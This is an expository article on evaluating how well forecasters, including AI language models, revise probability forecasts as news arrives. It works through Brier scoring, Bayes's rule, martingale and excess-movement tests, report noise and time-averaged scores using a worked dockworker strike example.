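# Judging whether AI systems update their predictions well as evidence arrives over time

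## What it means to update a forecast well

A probability forecast is a stated chance, between 0 and 1, that a defined event will happen, such as a 0.67 chance that dockworkers at a certain port will strike before 1 July. People who follow such a question for several weeks usually change their number in response to new evidence, which is called updating. All the numbers one forecaster gives on one question, in chronological order, make up a forecast series. Meteorologists worked out how to score probability forecasts in the middle of the twentieth century, and psychologists and economists have since studied how people revise them. Researchers now study the forecasts of language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, in the same ways, though Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, criticize most earlier work for treating prediction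 as a static task and ignoring how a forecast ought to change.

The strike question shows what a static test misses. Suppose Marta, Felix and Ruth all start with a forecast of 67% in late May and give a new one every week.

| Week | News | Marta | Felix | Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contract talks have stalled | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | Both sides return to the table | 67% | 15% | 40% |
| 3 | An anonymous post predicts a walkout | 67% | 60% | 42% |
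| 4 | A columnist predicts a deal | 67% | 20% | 40% |
| 5 | The talks collapse | 67% | 90% | 67% |
| 6 | Nothing new | 67% | 67% | 67% |

On 28 June the dockworkers walk out. This resolves the question, meaning that the outcome is known and the forecasts can be scored. The usual measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where a strike counts as 1 and no strike as 0. Lower is better. All three forecasters finished on 67%, so each scores (1 − 0.67)², or 0.11. Had there been no strike, each would have scored 0.45. Their final scores are equal either way, although a shipping firm that asked for advice in week 4 would have heard 67% from Marta, 20% from Felix and 40% from Ruth.

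### Scoring a single forecast

The score is named after Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), he wanted to stop forecasters from "playing the system", which meant giving whatever forecast would score well instead of what they thought would happen. In his example of ten rain forecasts, it rained three times. Brier added up the squared errors for both outcomes, rain and no rain, so his scale runs from 0 to 2, and the ten forecasts scored 0.19. A forecaster who could not tell one occasion from another would have done best by saying 30% every time, for a score of 0.42. For yes/no questions, many people now count only one of the two outcomes, as the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* does. This halves every score, and the strike scores above are calculated this way.

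Brier's score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters expect their best score when they report the probability they believe. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule strictly proper when no other report does equally well. In week 2, Ruth believes the probability of a strike is 40%. If she reports 40%, she expects a score of 0.24 on average (a 40% chance of 0.36 and a 60% chance of 0.16). If she copies Marta's 67%, she expects a worse score of 0.31. Squaring the error matters because, under a rule that scored the plain distance between forecast and outcome, she would expect 0.48 from reporting 40% and only 0.40 from reporting 0%, so she would do best by calling the strike impossible. Gneiting and Raftery treat higher scores as better, while *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes that most recent work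 treats lower ones as better.

A proper scoring rule gives Ruth a reason to report her 40% honestly. To judge whether she was right to move from 67% to 40%, one needs to know how strong the news was as evidence.

### How far evidence should move a forecast

Bayes's rule is the part of probability theory that answers this. It is simplest in odds, which set the chance that an event happens against the chance that it does not, so that 40% becomes 40 to 60, or 2 to 3. In the form that the University of Dundee gives in *Bayes' rule*,

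posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds.

The prior is the probability of an event before seeing the evidence, and the posterior is the probability after seeing it. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the event will happen, divided by the probability of seeing it if the event won't happen.

Ruth puts the chance of a strike at 40% when the talks collapse in week 5. Suppose talks collapse in 60% of disputes that end in a strike and in 20% of those that don't. A collapse is then three times as likely if a strike is coming. Multiplying her odds of 2 to 3 by three gives 6 to 3, a probability of 67%. Counting cases gives the same answer. Of 100 disputes like this one, 40 end in a strike, and talks collapse in 24 of those. Talks also collapse in 12 of the other 60, so 24 of the 36 disputes with a collapse end in a strike.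 Her drop in week 2 is the same update in reverse, because that week's news was a third as likely if a strike was coming as if it wasn't.

Because the likelihood ratio multiplies the odds, equally strong evidence changes a probability by different amounts depending on where it started. *Introduction to Bayes' rule* (Yudkowsky, 2016) describes a patient whose odds of being sick are 1 to 4, and a test that comes back positive for 90% of sick people and 30% of healthy ones. The likelihood ratio is again three, and a positive test raises the patient's probability of being sick by 23 points, from 20% to 43%. The same ratio moved Ruth 27 points, and it would move someone who began at 90% only six, to 96%. When a second newspaper reports the collapse of the talks, the likelihood ratio is close to one, because newspapers report a collapse whether or not a strike follows. A reader who multiplies by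 three again has counted one event twice.

Two people who give the same forecast should sometimes respond differently to the next observation. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, illustrate this with a coin of unknown bias. An observer who starts with every bias equally likely, and has seen *k* heads in *n* tosses, should give the next toss a (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2) chance of landing heads. One head in two tosses gives 50%, and so do twenty heads in forty. If the next toss is heads, the first observer should go to 60% and the second only to 51%, because forty tosses have already made a heavily biased coin very unlikely. Li and colleagues call the present forecast the content of a belief, and they call the number of new observations the belief is worth its weight. They gave language models either a record of 64 tosses or a summary of its counts, which is the same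 evidence, and then sixteen further tosses. In five of six models, forecasts that had matched before the further tosses diverged after them. So even a correct forecast is poor evidence of how a model will respond to new observations.

### Four errors

Underreaction is changing a forecast by less than the evidence warrants, and overreaction is changing it by more. In the example, the talks were three times as likely to collapse if a strike was coming as if it wasn't. If Ruth had gone from 40% to 50% when they collapsed, she would have treated this likelihood ratio as 1.5. If she had gone to 90%, she would have treated it as more than 13. *Belief patterns with information processing* (2024) defines the two errors in the same way, but adds that people who take in only part of the available information can apply Bayes's rule correctly to what they read and still underreact or overreact relative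 to all of it. Anyone who says a forecaster made either error therefore has to specify which evidence they mean.

Flip-flopping is repeated reversal that new evidence does not warrant. Felix flip-flops when he swings by 40 points or more on an anonymous post and a columnist's guess, and again in week 6 when he drops from 90% to 67% on no news. Ruth also went down and came back up, but she had good reason both times, so reversal is not a fault in itself. Stubbornness, the extreme form of underreaction, is keeping a forecast, or nearly keeping it, when the evidence warrants a change. Marta is stubborn in week 2, even though her number turned out well. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) mentions two explanations that psychologists have offered for stubbornness. One is belief perseverance, a failure to adjust even when the evidence shows that the first estimate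 was wrong. The other is that the forecaster considers the old number good enough. *Update Yourself Incrementally*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, recommends the opposite habit of lowering the probability a little for each small piece of contrary evidence, without treating any one piece as enough to disprove the belief.

Psychology gives reasons to expect both underreaction and overreaction to new evidence. Atanasov and colleagues contrast the old finding that people revise in the right direction but not far enough with the tendency to give too much weight to recent and memorable information. Underreaction can be large. In *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, a review of Philip Tetlock's study of expert forecasters, Collins reports how far experts revised their beliefs after events surprised them. By Tetlock's calculation, "foxes", who draw on many ideas, moved about 59% as far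 as Bayes's rule prescribed, and "hedgehogs", who reason from one big idea, moved 19% as far.

Those percentages are meaningful only because Tetlock had a prescribed change to divide by. The size of a revision alone doesn't show whether it was a good one. Atanasov and colleagues illustrate their measures with a forecaster who is asked whether Bashar al-Assad will cease to be president of Syria by May 2020, and who answers 25%, then 25% again, then 45%, then 9%. The two changes are large, averaging 28 points. The fall from 45% to 9% is right if the forecaster had just learned something about eight times as likely if Assad stays as if he goes, but a large overreaction if the news was a rumour. Repeating 25% may have been stubborn, or sensible if there was little news.

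Practical advice has the same difficulty. In *Ten Commandments for Aspiring Superforecasters*, Tetlock and Gardner (2015) tell readers to balance underreaction against overreaction. They write that the best forecasters often move only slightly, such as from 0.4 to 0.35, but also know how to make large updates when a signal is diagnostic. One reader of an online reprint objected that this advice gives too little context to find the balance. The objection is partly fair, because the likelihood ratio determines the balance, but someone has to estimate that ratio for most news.

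### What to judge a series against

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, imagine Abigail, who follows a presidential election and gives the Republicans a 35% chance of winning, then 54%, 78% and 44%. An evaluator could ask experts what each piece of news meant and compare her changes with theirs, or could check only whether her forecasts are consistent with one another, which doesn't require knowing what the news meant.

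The stricter way to judge an update is to compare it with a calculated correct answer, which researchers can do when they control the evidence. In the simplest experiment in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021), participants start at 50% and see one signal that is right with a known probability. If that probability is 70%, the correct forecast for the outcome it indicates is 70%, and researchers can measure how far any other answer is from it and in which direction. Across sixteen signal strengths, participants overreacted to weak signals and underreacted to strong ones. A study using only strong signals would have missed the overreaction. This standard is hard to apply when the strength of the evidence is unknown. In the strike example, nobody knows how much more likely a columnist is to predict a deal when one is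 coming, so the 60% and 20% are assumptions.

Checking internal consistency requires no such knowledge. Probability theory constrains a series of forecasts as a whole, mainly through the martingale property, which requires that the average of a forecaster's possible future probabilities equal the present probability. Forecasters who keep changing their minds by large amounts without growing more certain are probably violating it, whatever the news was. This standard can catch Felix, but it is of little use for judging Marta, because repeating a forecast breaks no law of probability. Augenblick and Rabin show that no single series of very small movements can prove a forecaster irrational. A series can also be perfectly consistent while resting on a false picture of how strikes begin.

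Scoring forecasts against outcomes checks them against real events, but the scores then depend a good deal on luck. In week 4, Marta's 67% scores 0.11 and Ruth's 40% scores a worse 0.36, even though Ruth read the news correctly and Marta ignored it. Averaging each forecaster's scores over the six weeks would still leave Ruth behind on this question. Yuan and colleagues object for this reason that scoring updates against the final result requires a forecaster to be an oracle and penalises justified uncertainty. They are right about a single question, but the objection loses its force over many questions because a proper score favours the correct probability on average. If the week 4 situation recurred many times, with a true chance of 40% each time, Ruth would average 0.24 and Marta 0.31. It would take about fifty independent questions for that gap to reach two standard errors from zero.

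*How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) describes two "gold standards" for judgment, coherence (agreement with the rules of probability and logic) and correspondence (agreement with the facts). Comparing a forecast with a calculated answer or checking it for consistency tests coherence, while scoring it against outcomes tests correspondence. Most of the studies they review found only weak links between the two, so a forecaster may do well on one and badly on the other. In their own results, however, "superforecasters", the top 2% in a large forecasting tournament, also did as well as or better than the comparison groups on coherence. Where neither gold standard is available, Mellers and colleagues use "silver standards", such as whether a judge treats like cases alike. In one study they cite, general practitioners estimated the risk of heart failure for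 45 written cases, five of which appeared twice. For 13% of the repeated cases, the two estimates differed by more than 20 points even though the evidence was the same.

When nobody can calculate the correct answer, researchers also use agreement with a crowd forecast, which combines many people's forecasts, as a substitute. They can measure this agreement before a question resolves, whereas ordinary scoring rules work only afterwards, as Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues point out in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*. Researchers rely on the crowd because an average of many people's beliefs tends to be more accurate than the individuals in the crowd, an argument Himmelstein (2021) summarises. Yuan and colleagues use the crowd forecast on Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, as a proxy for the ideal belief given the evidence to date, and compare the change in a model's forecast after a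 news item with the crowd's change over the same period.

A crowd's forecasts are an imperfect standard for judging a model's updates. Augenblick and colleagues found that prices in betting and options markets, which are crowd forecasts of a kind, moved too much when the outcome was far off and too little when it was near. A crowd may also have read things that the model has not, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot reproduce exactly what the Metaculus forecasters had seen. And if a forecaster understands a report a week before everyone else, a comparison with the crowd will count their update as an overreaction during that week.

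## What probability theory requires of a series of forecasts

The martingale property, under which the average of a forecaster's possible future probabilities equals the present one, follows from counting cases. Just before the week 5 news in the strike example, Ruth is at 40%. Talks collapse in 36 of 100 disputes like hers, and 24 of those end in a strike, so a collapse would take her to 67%. In the other 64 the talks continue, and 16 of those end in a strike, so continued talks would take her to 25%. Weighting each possible forecast by its chance gives

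0.36 × 0.667 + 0.64 × 0.25 = 0.40.

The average must be 40%, because the 24 strikes that follow a collapse and the 16 that don't are the same 40 strikes she counted at the start. The news sorts the cases into groups but doesn't change how many there are. The argument works for any number of possible news items and for any later date. *But… Why would p(doom) move like Brownian motion*, a forum post from a debate about forecasting an AI catastrophe, describes the property as a restatement of the law of total expectation, the theorem that an overall average equals the weighted average of the group averages.

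The rule limits how often a forecaster can expect a large change. Carlsmith points out in an essay on the same subject that a forecaster should never be more than 50% confident that their probability for something will later double, or more than 10% confident that it will increase to ten times its current value. If Ruth were 60% sure of reaching 80%, her average future forecast would be at least 48%, even if she fell to zero in every other case, so she should raise her forecast today.

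An outside evaluator must also assume that Ruth's probabilities match the real frequencies. The average in the rule uses her own probabilities for the news, but the evaluator sees only the news that came. Under this assumption, the two agree over many questions. If she starts at 67% on a set of disputes of which only 40% end in strikes, her forecasts will tend to fall as news arrives, even if she applies Bayes's rule perfectly. A violation can therefore come from a bad starting forecast as well as from bad updating.

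### Movement and uncertainty

Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, turned the martingale property into a test of how much a forecaster revises. They measure movement by adding up the squared changes in a series of forecasts, and uncertainty by p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for a forecast of 50% and zero for a forecast of 0% or 100%. This measure of uncertainty is also the Brier score an honest forecaster expects, which is why Ruth expected 0.24 when she reported 40%. Augenblick and Rabin prove that, over any period, a rational forecaster's expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty, whatever process generates the news.

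The 2019 draft of the paper illustrates this with someone who watches two tosses of a fair coin and forecasts the chance of two heads.

| Tosses | Forecast series | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 25%, 50%, 100% | 1/16 + 4/16 = 5/16 |
| Heads, tails | 25%, 50%, 0% | 1/16 + 4/16 = 5/16 |
| Tails, heads | 25%, 0%, 0% | 1/16 |
| Tails, tails | 25%, 0%, 0% | 1/16 |

The four outcomes are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16. The uncertainty at the start is 1/4 × 3/4, which is also 3/16, and it falls to zero by the end. No single series has a movement of 3/16, but the theorem applies only to the average. Any other question that starts at 25% and ends in certainty must have the same average movement, however the evidence arrives.

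The proof takes one line of algebra. Let *p* be the present forecast and *q* the next one. Movement minus uncertainty reduction for this one step is

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q).

The forecaster already knows *p*, so 2*p* − 1 is a fixed number. The martingale property makes *p* − *q* average zero, so their product also averages zero. Adding up the steps extends the result to a series of any length. For Ruth, a rise from 40% to 67% gives an excess of 0.053 and a fall to 25% gives −0.03. Weighted by their chances of 36% and 64%, these cancel exactly.

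The excess in this formula is positive when a forecast moves towards 50%, the point of greatest uncertainty, and negative when it moves away. Its average over many steps therefore measures whether forecasts tend to drift towards 50% or away from it. When a forecast is exactly 50%, the first factor is zero, so the test cannot detect an error in the next step. Augenblick and Rabin note that a forecaster who went from 50% to 75% every time would clearly violate the martingale property and still show no excess movement.

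Squaring the changes matters as much here as it does in the Brier score. Suppose a forecast starts at 50% and moves up or down one point at a time, with equal chances, until it reaches 0% or 100%. *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* points out that this takes about 2,500 steps on average. With ten-point steps it takes about 25. The average total distance is 2,500 points in the first case and 250 in the second, so distance alone is a poor guide to whether someone revises too much. The squared changes, with one point counted as 0.01, add up to an average of 0.25 in both cases, which equals the uncertainty at the start. The post concludes that if evidence arrived evenly over ten years, a forecaster should make a one-point change four or five times a week, though it acknowledges that real evidence comes in larger lumps. A rational forecaster can therefore make thousands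 of small changes without flip-flopping, but cannot expect to make many large ones.

### How much movement is too much

For a question that ends in certainty, expected movement equals the uncertainty at the start. Because movement can never be negative, the chance that it reaches at least *k* times the starting uncertainty is at most 1 in *k*. *A New Test of Excess Movement in Asset Prices* (Augenblick and Lazarus, 2023) considers a forecast that swings between 90% and 10%. Someone can always invent a sequence of news that would justify the swings after the fact, but such sequences must be rare. The starting uncertainty is 0.09 and each swing adds 0.64 to movement, so a rational forecaster has less than a 5% chance of making three swings.

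The same arithmetic applies to the three forecasters in the strike example. They all start at 67%, for an uncertainty of 0.22, and all move to 100% when the outcome is known. Including that last step, Marta's movement is 0.11, Ruth's is 0.26 and Felix's is 1.28. Felix moved almost six times as much as he should have expected to, but under the bound a rational forecaster could have up to a 17% chance of moving that much, so one question is not enough to show that he updates irrationally.

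Tighter bounds exist, but a single series is still hard to judge. For a question that starts at 50%, the simple bound sets the 5% cutoff at a movement of 5. In the 2019 draft, Augenblick and Rabin lower this to 2.69 by bounding the variance of movement and to 2.07 with a more complicated proof, and they suspect from numerical work that the true cutoff is about 1.31. All these figures allow for the worst possible pattern of news. In their simulations, the cutoff is about 0.65 when the news is a long run of independent signals, each right 75% of the time.

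Testing several questions together is much stronger than testing one, because rare runs of news are unlikely to recur. If Felix moved as much on six independent questions that all started at 67%, his total would exceed even the conservative cutoff for several series. Pooling questions can also reveal too little movement. Two hundred independent questions that start at 50% should produce a total movement of about 50, and Augenblick and Rabin calculate that a rational forecaster's total will fall between 14.6 and 85.4 at least 95% of the time. With only twenty questions, the upper limit is 16.2 and there is no lower limit.

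Augenblick and Rabin's main test lacks the worst-case guarantee but has more statistical power. The evaluator calculates movement minus uncertainty reduction for every change in every series, takes the average, and checks whether it differs from zero by more than chance would explain. The series can differ in length, subject and starting point. Dividing average movement by average uncertainty reduction gives a ratio that is easy to interpret, since 1.2 means 20% more movement than the gain in certainty justifies. The test assumes that the averages follow a normal curve, which fails when a dataset consists of very many tiny changes. Augenblick and Rabin simulated over 300,000 mixtures of possible changes and derived a rule of thumb that the total movement in the data should be at least 3. A cautious forecaster needs a lot of data to reach that total. Questions that start at 5% have an uncertainty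 of 0.0475 each, so it takes more than sixty of them.

### Which biases the test detects

To connect the test with known errors, Augenblick and Rabin let a forecaster give the wrong weight either to the prior or to the evidence. In their model,

posterior odds = (prior odds)^α × (likelihood ratio)^β.

Bayes's rule is the case where α and β are both 1. An α below 1 underweights the prior, which is base-rate neglect, and an α above 1 overweights it, which is the paper's version of confirmation bias. A β above 1 is overreaction, and a β below 1 is underreaction. In the paper's example, a forecaster at 20% receives a signal that is right 80% of the time. The signal has a 32% chance of supporting the event and a 68% chance of counting against it, and these chances let us calculate the average next forecast in each case.

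| Forecaster | After support | After contrary signal | Average next forecast | Excess movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 50% | 6% | 20% | 0 |
| Base-rate neglect (α = ½) | 67% | 11% | 29% | +0.053 |
| Overreaction (β = 2) | 80% | 2% | 27% | +0.040 |
| Underreaction (β = ½) | 33% | 11% | 18% | −0.011 |
| Confirmation bias (α = 2) | 20% | 2% | 7% | −0.075 |

Overreaction shifts the average forecast, even though the forecaster exaggerates good and bad news alike, because a forecast can't fall below 0%. Doubling the weight of the contrary signal lowers the forecast by only four more points, from 6% to 2%, while doing the same to the supporting signal raises it by 30, from 50% to 80%. Overreaction therefore moves the average towards 50%, and underreaction moves it further away.

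The size of the excess depends strongly on the bias. Augenblick and Rabin simulated forecasters who start at 50%, see twenty signals that are each right 75% of the time, and then learn the outcome. For overreaction and underreaction, the ratio of movement to uncertainty reduction was close to β, at 1.27 for a β of 1.25 and 0.73 for a β of 0.75. Base-rate neglect had a much larger effect, with a ratio of 2.44 for an α of 0.75, because a forecaster who keeps forgetting old evidence keeps moving back toward 50%. Confirmation bias had little effect, with a ratio of 0.90 for an α of 1.25.

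So a ratio above 1 can come from either overreacting to news or neglecting what came before it. To tell these apart, an evaluator needs to know how a Bayesian would have responded to the same signals. Both kinds of forecaster move more than the Bayesian, but the one who overreacts ends up more certain than the Bayesian, and the one who neglects the prior ends up less certain. On questions that resolve, confirmation bias can look like too little movement or too much, depending on whether the evaluator includes the outcome as the last point in the series. A strongly biased forecaster becomes nearly certain after a few signals and moves little from then on, but is often certain of the wrong thing, in which case the outcome adds one very large jump.

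Mild biases also take a lot of data to detect. In simulations with a β of 1.2, the excess-movement test detected the overreaction 10% of the time with ten series and 62% of the time with a hundred. A common alternative, which looks for correlation between one change and the next, detected it 14% of the time with a hundred. The excess-movement test did poorly on forecasters who updated correctly from a wrong starting point of 60%. It flagged 6% of those datasets, about the false-alarm rate, while checking whether the average change was zero flagged 52%.

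That simple check and the movement test are special cases of a more general test. Because the next change must average zero given everything known beforehand, its product with any quantity known beforehand must also average zero. The movement test uses 2*p* − 1 as that quantity. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) uses the forecast itself, by fitting a straight line that predicts each change from the forecast before it. The slope should be zero. A positive slope means that high forecasts tend to rise further and low ones to fall further, which is entrenchment, while a negative slope means that high forecasts tend to fall and low ones to rise.

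### Why a rational forecast can drift

The martingale property constrains only the average change in a rational forecast, which must be zero. The forecast can be very likely to fall a little, provided there is a small chance that it will rise a lot. A forecaster can therefore know that the number will probably be lower next week without having a reason to lower it now. People often assume that a rise and a fall must be equally likely, and so wrongly treat any steady trend in one direction as a mistake.

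Questions with a deadline work this way. Suppose an event has a 1% chance of happening on any given day, and the question is whether it will happen within 50 days. The chance that all 50 days pass quietly is 0.99 to the power of 50, or 60.5%, so the correct forecast is 39.5%. If nothing happens on the first day, only 49 days remain and the forecast should be 38.9%. If the event does happen, the forecast goes to 100%. The average is

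0.99 × 38.9% + 0.01 × 100% = 39.5%,

the same as before. The forecaster can be 99% sure that tomorrow's number will be lower and still be right not to lower it today. After 25 quiet days the forecast should be 22%, and in 60.5% of cases it slides all the way to zero without a single rise. A forecaster who tried to anticipate the slide by starting at 22% would be wrong, because the event happens in 39.5% of such cases. One who stayed at 39.5% through 25 quiet days would be stubborn, since each quiet day is weak evidence that the event won't happen in time.

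This example also shows why one series with very little movement cannot prove a forecaster irrational. The slide from 39.5% to zero has a movement of only 0.003, against a starting uncertainty of 0.24. The average across all outcomes still equals 0.24 because movement averages about 0.6 when the event happens. Augenblick and Rabin give the example of a politician who will win unless he commits a gaffe, so his chances rise slightly each day until the election. If the risk is spread over enough days, the movement in the series where he wins can be made arbitrarily small.

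Even without a deadline, a rational forecast can be more likely to move in one direction than the other. Consider a forecast of 90% and a signal that is right 75% of the time. There is a 70% chance that the signal will support the event and raise the forecast to 96%, and a 30% chance that it will lower the forecast to 75%. A rise is more than twice as likely as a fall, but less than half as large. Forecasters who favour one side should generally expect new evidence to support that side, and expect a larger change in their forecast if it doesn't. An evaluator who only counted rises and falls would mistake this pattern for entrenchment. The average change distinguishes the two, because it is zero for a rational forecaster and towards the favoured side for an entrenched one.

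Forecasts also show a trend when they are grouped by the eventual outcome. If the dispute in week 5 will end in a strike, the talks have a 60% chance of collapsing, and Ruth's next forecast averages 50%. If it will end in a deal, her next forecast averages 33%. Her average over all disputes is 40%. A study that selected only events that happened would find forecasts rising beforehand, even among perfect forecasters, so the tests are valid only on questions chosen without regard to how they turned out.

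Some philosophers doubt that changes in belief must average zero. According to *Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization*, a critical response on a rationality forum, Dorst's *Rational Polarization* argues that it can be rational to predict the direction in which one's beliefs will change, and applies this to political polarization. The response defends the standard view. If Dorst is right, an average change other than zero would show that someone departs from standard Bayesian updating, but not, without further argument, that they are unreasonable. Neither side disputes that forecasts can drift on deadline questions, because the average change there is still zero.

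### The forecaster who never updates

Marta kept her forecast at 67% for six weeks, through news that should have lowered it. Suppose she does this on many disputes, and strikes follow in 67% of them. Her forecasts are calibrated, meaning that events happen as often as she says they will, and she passes every test described so far. Until the outcome, her movement and uncertainty reduction are both zero. The outcome then adds a movement of 0.11 if there is a strike and 0.45 if there isn't. Weighted 67 to 33, these average 0.22, exactly the uncertainty she started with. Her changes also can't be predicted from her forecasts, since she makes none before the outcome.

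She passes the tests because her series of forecasts is correct for someone who receives no news. Augenblick and Rabin observe that a forecaster who ignores or misses a signal still satisfies the theorem, as does one who gives proper Bayesian forecasts for an entirely different stream of evidence, at least until the outcome contradicts them. Augenblick and Lazarus note that the martingale condition is weaker than full rationality for this reason. This weakness is useful in practice because an evaluator can collect forecasts once a week instead of after each news item without creating false alarms. Someone who skipped a minor report also hasn't necessarily done anything wrong. But for an AI system expected to follow the news, passing is weak evidence of competence, because a system that never reads any news can also pass.

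The tests do detect when a forecaster uses evidence and then forgets it. Augenblick and Rabin describe someone who bases each forecast on the latest signal alone. This person is perfectly calibrated, since events given a 75% chance happen 75% of the time. But the forecasts swing back and forth without ever becoming more certain, so the excess movement is enormous. Calibration and consistency are therefore separate requirements, and Marta's case shows that meeting both is still not enough.

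Ruth's choice in week 5 shows that a test of consistency can't detect whether a forecaster uses the news. If she ignores the news and stays at 40%, she expects a movement of 0.24, all of it on the day of the outcome. If she uses the news, she still expects 0.24 in total, but 0.04 of it comes in week 5 and 0.20 on the last day. The theorem fixes the total but not the timing. The timing matters for accuracy because the movement she expects on the last day is also the Brier score she expects for her last forecast. Using the news improves that score from 0.24 to 0.20, and scoring forecasts against outcomes can detect the improvement.

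### Noise in the reports

Both tests assume that the evaluator sees what the forecaster believes, but reported numbers usually contain some noise. A person may round or pick a number carelessly, and a language model may answer 38% one time and 43% the next without learning anything in between. If the errors average zero, have variance *s*² and are independent from one report to the next, they add an average of 2*s*² to the movement of each step, because each change contains the errors of two reports. They don't change the expected uncertainty reduction, since they lower the measured uncertainty equally at the start and end of a step. With a typical error of five points, *s*² is 0.0025, so noise adds 0.005 to the movement of each step. Over thirty daily reports it adds about 0.15, more than half the total movement expected on a question that starts at 50%.

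Augenblick and Rabin found smaller effects when they simulated human forecasters. In a twenty-signal series, errors that mostly stayed within ten points of the true belief raised the ratio of movement to uncertainty reduction from 1 to 1.084. The errors had to shrink as forecasts approached 0% or 100%, and most of the simulated forecasts quickly did. A series that stays near the middle for weeks accumulates more movement from such errors. Rounding had small and erratic effects, with a ratio of 1.001 when forecasts were rounded to the nearest 5% and 1.094 to the nearest 10%.

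Noise distorts the slope in the same direction. A report that is too high by accident counts as a high prior, and the next report will probably be lower, so forecasts appear to fall back when nothing has changed. For a rational forecaster, the measured slope is −*s*²/(*V* + *s*²) instead of zero, where *V* is the variance of the true forecasts across the dataset. If the standard deviation is 20 points for those forecasts and 5 points for the errors, the slope is about −0.06. A somewhat entrenched forecaster with a true slope of +0.05 would have a measured slope of about −0.01 and appear to overreact very slightly.

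Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, worked out corrections for both tests while studying how language models choose chemistry experiments. For the slope, they use the report before the current one as a stand-in for the prior, because its error doesn't affect the next change. For movement, they subtract an estimate of 2*s*² based on how strongly successive changes tend to have opposite signs. This pattern arises because an accidentally high report makes the change into it too large and the change out of it too small. They checked the corrections on a simulated agent that updates perfectly but reports with noise. Before correction, the agent had a slope of −0.035 and an excess movement of 0.024 per step, so both tests wrongly indicated overreaction. After correction, the slope was 0.002 and the excess −0.001, neither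 distinguishable from zero.

The movement correction can hide real flip-flopping. Felix's changes before the outcome were −52, +45, −40, +70 and −23 points, which alternate in sign as noise would. The correction would subtract more than his entire excess movement, so the result would show no problem with his updating. An evaluator can avoid this by asking the same question several times before any news arrives, which measures the noise directly. The evaluator still has to decide whether to remove that noise. Augenblick and Rabin argue that if large random swings reflect what a person really believes at each moment, they are a failure of rationality and belong in the result. For a shipping firm that asks a model about the strike once a day and acts on the answer, random swings do the same harm whether or not the model has a steadier underlying estimate. But a researcher who wants to know whether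 the model gives too much weight to news needs to remove them.

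## Scoring a whole series of forecasts

Marta passes every consistency test without reading any news. To find out whether forecasters use evidence, an evaluator has to compare their forecasts with what happened. For a series, the usual method is to average the Brier scores of the forecasts in force on each day. If a question is open for *n* days, *q*₁ to *q*ₙ are the daily forecasts, and *x* is the outcome (1 or 0), then

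time-averaged score = [(q₁ − x)² + (q₂ − x)² + … + (qₙ − x)²] / n.

A forecast stays in force until the forecaster replaces it, so 60% on Monday followed by silence counts as 60% on Tuesday too.

People who are right early get better time-averaged scores. Suppose two people each move from 50% to 90% on a question that is open for 100 days, one after 10 days and the other after 60. If the event happens, both have a final score of 0.01, but their time-averaged scores are 0.034 and 0.154. If it doesn't happen, the early mover does worse, scoring 0.754 to the late mover's 0.474. Moving early therefore improves the expected score only if the evidence supports the move. If 90% was the right forecast from day 10 onwards, the early mover's expected score is 0.106 and the late mover's is 0.186.

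### What an error costs

When the evidence supports a probability of *p* and a forecaster reports *q*, the expected Brier score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The first term is the uncertainty in the question, which no forecaster can avoid. The second is the penalty for the forecaster's error. Goel, Chandak and colleagues (2026) prove the same result for questions with many possible answers, where the squared distances are summed over the answers. Their paper presents *FutureSim*, a test in which language models forecast while past news arrives day by day.

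This formula scores flip-flopping and stubbornness on the same scale. Suppose the evidence supports 80% for as long as a question is open. The best expected score is then 0.16. A forecaster who stays at 50% has an expected score of 0.25, because every forecast is 30 points off. One who alternates between 60% and 100% has an expected score of 0.20, because every forecast is 20 points off. Staying at 60% throughout would also give 0.20, so an evaluator needs the movement test to tell the two faults apart. A reader could correct the alternating series by averaging successive reports, which gives 80%, but averaging doesn't help when the forecast never moves.

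The strike example shows how far the scores on one question can be from the expected penalty. The last column is the average squared distance from Ruth's forecasts over the six weeks, with her forecasts taken as correct.

| Forecaster | Average score if there is a strike | Average score if there isn't | Expected cost of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marta | 0.11 | 0.45 | 0.035 |
| Felix | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.031 |
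| Ruth | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0 |

Marta has the best score because the dockworkers did walk out, but in expectation her stubbornness hurt her score slightly more than Felix's swings hurt his. She was about 26 points too high for three weeks. Felix was wrong for four weeks, by a similar amount in two of them and by less in the other two.

Random noise in the reports matters much less here than in the movement test. Errors with a typical size of five percentage points add 0.0025 to the expected score regardless of the number of reports, but their effect on movement grows with every report.

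The formula also gives the expected penalty for ignoring news. If Ruth stays at 40% in week 5 whatever happens, there is a 36% chance that she will be 27 points too low and a 64% chance that she will be 15 points too high. Her average squared distance from the correct forecast is 0.04, which equals the expected reduction in uncertainty that she misses. The two are equal by Augenblick and Rabin's theorem, because the squared distance is the movement she skipped. This holds after any number of news items, because successive changes in a correct forecast are uncorrelated and their expected squares add up. A frozen forecaster's expected penalty on each day is therefore the total expected uncertainty reduction missed so far.

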